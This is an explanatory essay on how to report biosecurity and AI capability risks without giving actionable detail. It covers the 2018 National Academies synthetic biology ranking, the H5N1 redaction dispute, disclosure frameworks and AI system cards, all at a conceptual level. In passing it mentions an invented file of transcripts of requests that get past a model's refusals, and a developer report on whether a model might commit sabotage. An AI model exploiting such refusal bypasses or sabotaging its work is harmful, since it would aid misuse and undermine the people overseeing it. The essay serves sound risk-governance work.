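# Non-actionable threat reporting: how to describe a risk without explaining how to cause it

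## The 2018 National Academies report and the rule it followed

Non-actionable threat reporting means telling readers which dangers deserve concern, how much and why, while leaving out details that would help someone cause harm. It matters a great deal in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent the misuse of biology, and AI developers now face the same task when they publish what their systems could help a criminal do. The National Academies, a private, nonprofit institution that advises the US government on science, medicine and engineering, published a well-documented model in June 2018. In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, thirteen experts ranked twelve ways of misusing modern biology by how much worry each deserved.

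The practice exists because defenders and attackers read the same documents. A health department cannot prepare for a danger nobody has described to it, and a legislature is unlikely to fund defences against a threat that is only hinted at. But a full description may also reach someone who wants to carry out the attack, and may save them a lot of work.

A school exam can illustrate the vocabulary. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises when true information spreads and enables someone to cause harm. For example, pupils could ruin an exam if they learned that the answer key was in an unlocked cabinet. An *attention hazard* is a risk created by drawing a bad actor's attention to a danger, even without supplying a method. If a head teacher announces that cheating on the new online test is worryingly easy, pupils who had never thought of cheating may start looking for a way. The US National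 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity defines *dual-use research* as research with "the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". A study of how pupils cheat would qualify, since both examiners and cheats could learn from it.

*Actionable detail* is information that brings a reader closer to causing the harm, such as a named agent, a quantity, a sequence of steps or a working exploit. Biosecurity texts also call it "enabling". "Exam security here is poor" contains no actionable detail, but adding the room number and the hour when the cabinet is open would make it actionable. Cutting such detail reduces the information hazard, but it does much less to reduce the attention hazard, because any published list of dangers still draws attention to them.

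### Two earlier disputes

The Academies had fought over this line twice before 2018. In September 2002 their operating arm, the National Research Council, released *Countering Agricultural Bioterrorism*. The US Department of Agriculture had commissioned the study but tried to stop its release, according to the Associated Press article *United States vulnerable to terrorist attack on food supply* (Gersema 2002), although the government did not claim that the text contained classified information. The National Academies' press release, *Better Plan Needed to Protect U.S. Agriculture From Bioterror Attack* (2002), describes a compromise in which the Academies submitted the report for a classification review and then, "at its own discretion", moved some specific material into an appendix closed to the public. CIDRAP News' *Experts call for national plan to cope with agricultural bioterrorism*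 (2002) reported that the appendix held detailed descriptions of several pathogens.

The Academy's executive officer told Gersema that another reason for the cut was the committee's use of some classified documents. "Clearly the academy does not want to provide a road map for terrorists," he added. The 123 public pages still included the committee's finding that it could locate no publicly available national plan for defending agriculture, and its recommendations for a laboratory network and a short threat list for planners. Redaction, or removing passages and publishing the rest, seems to have weakened the committee's argument only a little, because a reader can weigh the case for more laboratories without a profile of each pathogen.

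The phrase "road map" came up again three years later, this time as an accusation against the Academy's own journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The journal had accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University that modelled a deliberate poisoning of the US milk supply. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to hold it back, according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. The editors had not received such a request before. PNAS had already handled more than a hundred papers involving agents in the government's most serious bioterrorism category, and Campbell, in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, recorded no decision to delay, modify or refuse any of them before this one.

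PNAS waited four weeks, met with officials, and on 28 June 2005 published the paper "as originally accepted", according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, argued in an editorial that a terrorist would find nothing important in it that was not already on the web. He also thought publishing it could help, because many food-protection guidelines were voluntary and public alarm might improve compliance. The health department still objected, and its spokesman told CBS News that if things went wrong, his department "and not the Academy" would have to deal with it. This objection is serious, and Alberts's point about the web does not answer it, since the people who judged the paper safe would not be the ones managing the emergency. The delay was still useful, because Alberts learned in the meetings that processing had improved since 2001,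 so the country might be safer than the paper estimated.

In 2002 the Academies withheld material that the government had not classified, but in 2005 they published material despite the government's wish to withhold it. Perhaps both decisions were right. Only people with access to the 2002 appendix can check whether it would have passed Alberts's test of being already available. Journals had promised in 2003 to review sensitive papers, but Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Nature News in *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) that the promise was not enough: "We need real guidelines".

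### From twelve capabilities to one ranking

Both disputes concerned finished texts. The 2018 study began from a different position, because its committee planned for a public document from the start.

The US Department of Defense commissioned the report in 2016 through its chemical and biological defence programme. It wanted to know what security concerns synthetic biology might raise, when they might arise, and what anyone could do about them. Synthetic biology is a loose term for the concepts and tools that let people modify or create organisms. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee whose other members came from universities, government laboratories, a state public-health laboratory and industry. One member worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, which the Academies disclosed as an unavoidable conflict of interest. The committee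 deliberated for about thirteen months and held seven meetings, three of them partly open, and two public webinars.

Halfway through the study, the committee published an interim report, *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2017), and invited comments through an online survey. The interim report assessed technologies. The final report assessed capabilities, meaning what someone could do with a collection of technologies, because the committee reasoned that a technology is not inherently harmful. Denton, in *NASEM Report*, a commentary from George Mason University, thought this was perhaps the most influential aspect of the study. Describing capabilities also suits non-actionable reporting, because a budget officer can understand the concern from a phrase like "making existing bacteria more dangerous", which doesn't explain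 how to do it.

The committee judged each capability on four factors.

| Factor | What the committee considered | Concern rises when |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use, rate of development, barriers to use, synergy with other technologies | More people can use the tools |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, scope of casualties, predictability of results | The harm would be wide and the result predictable |
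| Requirements of actors | Access to expertise, access to resources, size of the organisation needed | A small group with modest means could manage it |
| Potential for mitigation | Deterrence and prevention, recognising an attack, tracing the attacker, managing the consequences | Defenders could do little |

These factors have no numerical scales or weights because they overlap. A tool that is easy to use also demands less expertise, so a scheme that added up points for both would count one fact twice. The National Academies committee left later users free to address this by, for example, modelling the correlations or multiplying scores instead of adding them, but warned of the complexity. Leaving out numbers also made it easier for the experts to agree. The committee held that this lost nothing, as all its judgements were relative anyway. That is fair for the order of the ranking, but readers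 can't tell from it how far apart two neighbouring entries are.

Members assessed the capabilities one factor at a time. For usability, they discussed the first capability's technology and drew it as a bar near the middle of a line running from low to high. They placed the second capability by comparing it with the first, the third by comparing it with both, and so on, drawing a wider bar where they were less sure or where the cases varied more. Then they repeated the exercise for the other factors and divided each line into five bands. One bar was so wide that they split its capability, "re-creating known pathogens", into separate entries for viruses and bacteria, which finished three bands apart. A single entry would have led readers to worry too little about one and too much about the other.

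Finally, in what the committee called a holistic assessment, members considered all the capabilities together and decided on an overall ranking, which they divided into five bands.

| Relative level of concern | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known pathogenic viruses; making biochemicals via in situ synthesis (inside the body); making existing bacteria more dangerous |
| Moderate to high | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by exploiting natural metabolic pathways; making existing viruses more dangerous |
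| Moderate | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by creating novel metabolic pathways; modifying people's microbiome, immune system or genome (three separate capabilities) |
| Lower | Re-creating known pathogenic bacteria; creating new pathogens |
| Minimal | Modifying the human genome using human gene drives (genetic elements designed to spread by inheritance) |

Two capabilities can be in the same band for different reasons, and the committee warned readers not to treat a place in one band as a multiple of a place in the band below.

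The National Academies committee ranked capabilities holistically, and its ranking does not always match the ratings it published for each capability on the separate factors. One capability in the second band has ratings equal to or higher than those of two top-band capabilities on all four factors, so no system of positive weights could put it below them. The committee had allowed for this, explaining that the factors were there to inform members' judgement and that members might bring in additional information at the final step. It also said that biology and skill generally constrain second-band capabilities more, but skill is already one of the things the factors measure. Readers therefore cannot trace how the committee reached this placement and have to trust its judgement.

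### Open sources and the word "concern"

The National Academies committee wrote in its introductory chapter that the level of information and detail it gave about misuses was "neither comprehensive nor enabling." The same chapter contains most of what allowed the committee to describe it that way.

Members used no classified information as evidence or in their deliberations. They could therefore share draft ideas with outside biologists and take criticism in public, and, unlike in 2002, nobody had to cut secrets out at the end. Using only open sources does not by itself settle whether something should be published. Officials objected to the milk paper even though its authors said much of the information was on the internet.

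Working without intelligence also limited what the committee could claim. It defined a *threat* as an actor's capability together with the actor's intent, and *risk* as the likelihood and severity of harm. Members knew nothing about the intentions of particular actors, so they could estimate neither. They wrote instead about *concern*, a relative judgement of how much worry a capability deserves, made without estimating the probability of an attack. The term is more exact here because it presents the ranking as expert opinion about possible misuse, without claiming knowledge of anybody's plans. The sponsor, which does have intelligence, could add it later and privately turn concern into an estimate of risk. This is a simple form of tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail.

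The committee's choice to rank capabilities rather than work through scenarios probably also helped. Security analysts often use scenarios, which specify an agent, an attacker and a population. The committee considered that approach and saw two weaknesses in it for biodefence: there are few real cases to learn from, and the list of imaginable attacks is endless. It gave no security reason for its choice, but a scenario consists largely of the particulars that a non-actionable report has to leave out, and a ranking of capabilities can omit most of them.

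The sponsor's question about timing was harder to answer in this style. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024), a later paper on the same framework, the study was supposed to provide a timeframe for new vulnerabilities. The committee offered no dates because it thought precise prediction was impossible. Instead, it supplied a table of bottlenecks. For most of the capabilities, the table gives the current obstacle and the kind of scientific progress that would reduce it, with shading where commercial demand is driving research. A defence analyst who sees such progress in the journals knows which capability's ranking to reconsider. The table is the most delicate part of the document, since listing the obstacles also shows people what they would have to solve. The committee kept the entries to broad areas of research.

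### Reactions to the ranking, and the missing test

Pamela Silver, a Harvard synthetic biologist who had reviewed the draft, called the assessment timely but worried about its ranking. She said in KQED's *Report for Defense Department Ranks Top Threats From Synthetic Biology* that somebody might pick out "the three things we have to worry about the most" and ignore the rest. A top three is also an attention hazard because it could point attackers to the most worrying threats. The committee's only protection against this was that many of the concepts, as it noted, were already regularly discussed in open meetings.

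Another difficulty had surfaced a month before publication, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where one of the committee's members worked, ran an exercise for senior officials around a fictional pandemic. The committee placed this kind of scenario in its second-lowest band. Tom Inglesby, the centre's director, told KQED that he wanted to show there are different ways of getting to a pandemic. The exercise and the ranking are compatible, because something can be very hard to do and catastrophic if done. The committee's factor ratings separate difficulty from consequences, but the single ordered list, which most readers will remember, combines them.

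The list is also easy to misread as a ranking of biological dangers in general, especially for a newspaper reader who sees "highest concern" and doesn't know the limits of the committee's task. The committee did not compare synthetic biology with natural epidemics or older kinds of weapon, or consider whether an attacker would prefer a traditional route to the same end. Sceptics had argued for years that natural pathogens might be easier to use and just as effective, and the ranking does not address that argument. Experts who answered the broader question in a 2026 survey, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, tended to worry most about naturally occurring pathogens. Denton listed other omissions, including laboratory safety, the benefits of the research, and attacks on plants and animals. All of these lay outside the committee's task.

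The larger gap for anyone who wants to copy the model is that the National Academies committee never defined "enabling." Its terminology section defines only agent, actor, target, capability, vulnerability, concern, threat and risk. Imperiale used the word in another sense in the National Academies' news release, *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018), where "enabling developments" are scientific advances. The committee also named laboratory techniques and cited the papers that introduced them, so the rule was not simply to avoid technical material. The committee drew its line somewhere between a technique that every biologist knows and a usable plan, but a later writer has to guess exactly where.

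It is also unclear who checked the 2018 report for security risks. Appendix F describes the study's methods, covering the meetings, speakers, webinars and public survey, but records no security review. Fifteen outside scientists and policy experts read the draft, but the stated purpose of their review was to assess its quality, objectivity, evidence and fit with the assignment, and their comments remain confidential. *Strategies for Identifying and Addressing Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2019), a National Academies brief on a follow-up workshop, mentions in its background paragraph that the 2018 report "underwent security review" before its release. It does not say who the reviewers were, what standard they applied or whether they asked for any changes.

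## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

The 2018 committee never said where "enabling" begins, so anyone writing a similar report has to decide fact by fact. Working in a fixed order helps, because a writer who only searches a finished draft for alarming sentences will tend to cut whatever looks technical and keep whatever sounds general, and either choice can be wrong.

1. State the decision that the report must inform.
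2. List each piece of information that might go into it.
3. Ask whom each piece helps, and how much it adds to what they already have.
4. Choose the most general wording that still supports the decision.
5. Assign an audience to each piece, including the details that the general wording leaves out.
6. Get someone outside the project to review the result.
7. Set a date to reconsider.

The writer should be able to state the decision the report informs in one sentence, such as "Should the ministry pay for a second testing laboratory?" The writer can then consider removing any detail that would not change the answer, however interesting. Listing the details separately matters because one paragraph of a draft often contains a finding, a method, a name and a citation, and the writer may want to treat each differently.

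*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends that researchers anticipate hazards before they do the work, compare how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Most of these steps are based on those three recommendations.

Decisions about what to publish should start early because late secrecy can backfire. A public dispute over whether a finding should have been published draws attention to the finding, and bad actors can learn from it which approaches experts fear. At RAND, a US research organisation, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, designed forms that raise the question of disclosure at the start of a project. Project leaders submit a short form, which takes under half an hour, with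 their proposal. They fill in a longer one within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint, and repeat both before publication. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, wanted experts to review some virology experiments confidentially at the planning stage. A colleague can then suggest a safer way to get the same benefit, whereas usually only the wording can change once a manuscript exists.

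### Whom a detail helps, and by how much

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Someone planning harm usually needs several pieces of information, and each piece is less hazardous while many of the others remain unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish. It may be a broadly useful innovation or practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, rather than an experimental result.

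Whether to publish also depends on who might misuse the information. If the worry is a few sophisticated groups, publishing a fact that is easy to discover adds little risk, since they probably know it already. If the worry is a large number of unskilled people, many of them might never have discovered the same fact on their own. Alberts's defence of the milk paper, that a terrorist could find the important parts on the web, is therefore more convincing when the threat is a state laboratory than when it is an amateur.

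Esvelt objected even to citing hazardous material that is already public. He argued that each citation or link may seem nearly harmless, but together they create "a tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous technical details become easy for everyone to find. He deliberately left references out of his own paragraph about hazardous material online.

Leaving out a citation prevents readers from checking the claim. Esvelt himself cited the virus-construction paper that had prompted his article, perhaps because the press had already covered it widely. A reasonable compromise is to cite a policy review for the claim that a danger exists and give the technical reference only to reviewers.

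Writers can easily neglect how much publishing would help good actors. In 2013 researchers reported what they took for a new type of botulinum toxin. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins didn't work against it. This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most of the people who might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories received the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new terror weapon, well short of a global catastrophe, and leaned towards at least limited disclosure. They wanted stronger reasons for publishing a 2001 paper on a modified mouse virus, because they thought the worst case there could threaten civilisation.

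They also treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. This is a sound default, but in the toxin case caution kept out the laboratories that could have resolved the uncertainty.

### How general the wording should be

To choose the most general wording, a writer needs a way to judge how actionable a sentence is. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) introduces a four-level scale for grading what AI chatbots disclose about biomedical topics, and writers can easily apply it to their own drafts. The exam examples here are invented.

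| Level | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Refusal | No relevant technical information | "The school does not discuss exam security." |
| 1: Conceptual | Concepts or principles, with no critical conditions or usable workflow | "Answer keys are poorly protected." |
| 2: Detailed | Some relevant parameters, materials or steps, but no complete workflow | "The key is in an unlocked cabinet in Room 12." |
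| 3: Executable | A coherent workflow with the main materials, ordered steps and conditions | "Room 12 is empty from 12:10. Go in, open the cabinet, photograph the key and put it back." |

A non-actionable public report should normally stay at level 1. The software that Zhu and colleagues wrote to assign the levels checks for named materials and equipment, descriptions of handling or preparation, ordered steps, and quantities such as durations, temperatures and concentrations. An editor could check for much the same things by hand. Numbers count only in a relevant technical context, so publication years and figures that appear only in a warning do not. An opening disclaimer does not lower the level if details follow it.

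Zhu and colleagues call their levels proxies for the severity of a disclosure, and they did not test whether the disclosed information was correct or sufficient to act on. The scale can also conflict with the puzzle test. The most dangerous sentence in a document may be graded level 1 if it supplies the missing idea, even when a level 2 sentence full of temperatures only repeats what every student learns. The scale also does not measure attention hazards. The Geneva protocols would have been graded no higher than level 1, but according to Lewis and colleagues, their international repudiation of biological weapons informed Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and inspired the Japanese programme.

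### The H5N1 papers and the missing channel

When a report describes a risk only in general terms, somebody has to decide who receives the details it leaves out. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts before *Science* and *Nature* published them. That December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The official statements appear in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

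This was enough for governments deciding whether to prepare for an H5N1 pandemic, since they needed to know little more than that the virus could adapt to mammals. But laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted the specific mutations, which the board proposed to remove, to help them decide which viruses to worry about. Lewis and colleagues describe the dilemma by counting nature among the bad actors. More disclosure helps people who would deliberately misuse the information, while less disclosure "aids" the natural virus by withholding knowledge needed to monitor and control it.

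*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals' editors would consider redacted versions only if there was a system of secure access for people with a legitimate need, and that *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan". The government said it was working on such a system.

There was no established system for publishing a redacted paper and sharing the full details only with selected people. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces this gap to a 1985 US directive that allowed for open publication or classification, "and nothing in between". Classification was impractical for work that scientists had already done in an unclassified setting. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, who read the full and redacted versions of two papers under tight security. They discussed who would control access, by what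 criteria, and whether recipients could keep the details confidential, and they found no arrangement that could work quickly across so many countries. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts because the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) cites, as one reason, new data and clarifications from the researchers, which persuaded the majority that the results were "not immediately enabling". The minority called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling", so experts who had read the same manuscript disagreed about how to apply the word. One board member,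 Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. There was still no mechanism for controlled access in November, when the board issued its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

A writer who plans to cut something should first name the people who need it and the organisation that will give it to them. If no organisation will, the writer must choose between publishing the detail and suppressing it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes one way to share withheld details. The company worked with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to set up tiered access to the data and methods behind one of its own papers. But such a channel can leak, and one expert consulted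 by Atanda and colleagues warned that information is very hard to control after it goes to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

### Three audiences for AI evaluations

AI developers face the same choice when they report capability evaluations, which in this case test what an AI system can do in biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three audiences for these reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, drew up the scheme from discussions with experts.

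| Audience | Items that normally belong here | Items whose tier may change with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; profile of human participants; study limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main high-level findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; high-level account of model enhancements |
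| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

Trusted networks include government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and important vendors. The private tier is for those responsible for safeguarding the system, mainly its developer and sometimes a government agency. A *threat model* describes who could cause a harm, how, and with what resources, so the Forum keeps complete ones from the public. Enhancements are techniques that improve an AI model's performance, such as extra training or added tools.

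An item may be shared more or less widely depending on the results. The name of the tested model is normally public, but the Forum would withhold it if the evaluation exposed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, unless the public already had access to the model. A vulnerability starts in the private tier but may be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it. Under the footnotes, developers may also withhold the biological sub-domain or keep participant profiles vague, although the table does not mark either item as dependent on results. With these exceptions, a company could follow the scheme and still publish very little.

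The Forum's experts disagreed about enhancements. Many wanted developers to publish them, since a low score means little if the testers barely tried to raise it. Others worried about pointing misusers towards dangerous capabilities. With no consensus, the Forum put enhancements in the trusted tier, but suggested that developers might publish the hours they spent on them or a general principle such as "tool use". Some experts also wanted developers to share more in every category when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Their argument is persuasive, because such a result gives misusers less to exploit and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. The Forum acknowledges that people may dispute its other placements too.

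### Outside review and the date to reconsider

In the RAND procedure, managers can ask an independent group that includes outside experts to review the work, but the managers make the final decision. Likelihood and consequence are each scored from 1 to 5, and a grid matches each pair of scores to one of four outcomes: releasing everything, publishing without hazardous parts such as methods, sharing only with selected people, or not doing the research. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 lead to publication without the methods or sensitive data.

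The grid is coarse where mistakes would do the most harm. A 1% chance and a 0.01% chance can fall in the same box, although the expected damage differs a hundredfold if the harm is equal. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and advise judging unlikely but grave events separately. The tool the NSABB used for the H5N1 papers handles the gravest cases differently. After listing the risks, and before weighing any benefits, reviewers ask whether any benefit could outweigh the danger. If one could, they can adjust a communication's content, timing or distribution.

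The plan should address timing separately because hazards change. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more dangerous when a technique it depends on gets cheaper. A new countermeasure can make it less dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. A preset period is weak by itself, since a flaw that is still unfixed when the period ends is as useful to an attacker as it was at the start. Developers should therefore review the decision at that point instead of releasing the information automatically.

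### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, and brewer's yeast stands in for the sensitive subject. A developer tests a model called Larch on 100 questions about why laboratory experiments fail. Larch answers 62 correctly, and experts answer 40 on average. Officials have to decide whether the model's safeguards are adequate for release. The public version could read:

> Larch correctly answered 62 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions in microbiology, while twelve experienced microbiologists averaged 40. One question asked why a yeast culture had stopped growing. The developer rates the risk as medium before safeguards and low after them. The test involved no laboratory work and did not measure uplift (how much better people perform with Larch than with the internet alone). With only 100 questions, each score could be off by up to about ten points.

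This stays at level 1 of the BioDisclose scale. The version for trusted networks adds the detail that other evaluators need:

> Larch's lead comes from questions on contamination (31 of 40, against 13 for experts) and growth conditions (24 of 35, against 14). It trails on interpreting photographs (7 of 25, against 13). The threat model is an untrained home brewer who has a starter culture but gives up after failed batches. Evaluators gave Larch a search tool and spent 60 hours improving its performance.

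The breakdown stays out of the public version because it would show the home brewer which problems to bring to Larch. The private version is mostly a file of evidence:

> This file contains all 100 questions with answers, the list of yeast papers in Larch's training data, and transcripts of a type of request that gets past Larch's refusals. The security team will review access to the file when it has fixed the flaw or in 12 months, whichever comes first.

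Now suppose that the developer had set its danger threshold at 60 correct answers. The Forum's guidance allows it to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall risk level:

> An unreleased model has reached the developer's danger threshold in microbiology. The risk is high before safeguards and medium after them. The developer has postponed release.

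The public version no longer includes the scores, the sample question or the model's name. The breakdown by topic and the full threat model move from the trusted version to the private one, and trusted networks learn only that Larch outperformed experts overall.

The developer withheld the fuller version because of a difference of two correct answers, on a test with a margin of error of about ten. Another set of 100 questions could easily have put Larch below 60 and left the fuller version public, so the developer should decide before testing begins how it will report a score close to 60. Officials still have to judge the safeguards, and the public version now gives them almost no information for doing so. They would need access to the private file, or a report from an outside reviewer who has read it.

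## What AI risk reports publish and withhold

AI risk reports now reflect these choices about real findings. Some started from the 2018 report, though they seem to have borrowed its way of organising concerns more than its rule about detail.

### What AI researchers took from the 2018 report

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the closest successor to their 2018 report. The US Department of Defense requested the study, which uses the 2018 framework to assess AI tools trained on biological data. The National Academies suggest using the two reports together. The new study kept two of the 2018 limits: the committee saw no classified information, and it did not intend its report as a threat assessment.

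The 2025 committee acknowledged that it is very difficult to decide in advance which pieces of information to classify or protect, because basic biology advances in small increments. It added that the balance between openness and control often depends on how the people in charge perceive the risks, because no objective formula can set it. This is probably true, but it doesn't help a writer define "enabling".

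Other researchers borrowed more selectively from the 2018 report. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, cites its framework for judging relative concern. Walsh compares pairs of imagined attacks, one with AI and one without, and rates the difficulty of each stage as low, medium or high. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites the report on the difficulty of the laboratory work, but also estimates probabilities, which the 2018 committee declined to do. Righetti puts the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The 90% range around the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

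A figure like 1.0% helps an official decide whether safeguards are worth their cost, but it doesn't help an attacker. Leaving out probabilities therefore did little to make the 2018 report safe to publish. The reasoning behind such a figure is riskier to publish, because readers can check an estimate of difficulty only if the author discusses the obstacles, and that discussion could help an attacker. The 2018 committee had the same problem with its table of bottlenecks.

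These citations refer to the 2018 report's framework and its evidence about difficulty, not to its restraint. Later AI reports also leave out actionable detail, but that is weak evidence that the 2018 report influenced them. Weapons treaties, commercial secrecy and the memory of the H5N1 dispute would all give a careful writer reason to do the same.

### The international report and its missing evidence

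The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) summarises existing research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts provided guidance. Its chapter on biological and chemical risks compares AI systems with human experts and has no ranking like that of 2018. It plots the best AI score on each weapons-relevant benchmark as a percentage of what experts achieve. On one test, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of specialists at working out why virology procedures had failed. The chapter shows how capable the systems are without including any of the test questions.

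Totals and percentages serve the same purpose. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Webster and colleagues, who judged that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Together, these figures mean that about one in seven of the top tools has high potential for misuse and is free for anyone to download. A legislator can act on that proportion, but it does not show a misuser which tools to try. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, Bengio and colleagues name a freely available tool of a worrying kind and cite the paper behind it. Esvelt kept such references out of his own article and would presumably have objected.

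Much of the evidence a government would want was unavailable to Bengio and colleagues. Developers consider some test results sensitive and withhold them entirely, and governments often classify data on how states use AI. Other evidence does not exist because the experiments needed to produce it could be illegal. Researchers who study how far AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. This problem is worst for studies that measure how much AI helps people with practical tasks.

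Researchers often test how much AI helps people with harmless proxy tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Using a proxy makes the experiment lawful and the result much safer to publish, but readers have to accept that help with the harmless task would carry over to the dangerous one, which nobody can check directly. Proxy results have changed quickly. Early studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and tested models that soon became outdated. In a later Anthropic study, AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on proxies for acquiring a biological weapon.

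Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, evaluators usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. Unpublished evidence is scattered among companies and governments, so quite possibly nobody has read all of it.

### A new model, its results and its threshold

Developers know more about their own systems than outsiders do, and they decide how much to publish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic is applying tiered disclosure to capabilities as well as documents.

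Anthropic describes its safety tests in a system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model. One threshold it tests for is called CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the previous Mythos model, describes CB-2 as the point where a well-resourced team could use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon.

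*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new system card, quotes the main results. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored the teams' reports.

- No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.
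- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 respectively said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it judged poorly which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

This is informative and stays at the conceptual level of the BioDisclose scale, because none of it reveals what the teams proposed. Most of it also fits the public tier of the Frontier Model Forum's scheme.

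Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but fairly complained that readers need to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. The threshold is described in words and the results are scores, so an outsider cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 5, or an estimate of 30 days saved, would have changed the decision. Security is not a good reason to withhold a cut-off, since an attacker would learn nothing about biology from "we would act at 6 out of 10". A better reason is that a strict cut-off is unreliable when a test has only 16 participants per scenario. Anthropic could still publish a range of scores that would lead it to run more tests or ask for outside advice.

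OpenAI's framework also describes its threshold in words. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI designates a model "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". In 2025 the company treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they had reached that level. A precautionary label like this is safe to publish. The public learns from it that extra safeguards are in place, but much less about how dangerous the model would be without them.

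### Redactions and the reasons for them

In a February 2026 report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, Anthropic says it removed text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse directly, and text that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". These reasons deserve different treatment because a company has no obvious interest in exaggerating a misuse risk, but it always has an interest in keeping secrets from competitors, and it alone judges the public benefit. A good report would state which reason applies to each redaction.

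Anthropic shared the removed text with an internal stress-testing team, its technical staff more broadly and some outside reviewers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a version that included five passages missing from the public one, few enough for an outside reviewer to consider each removal separately (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

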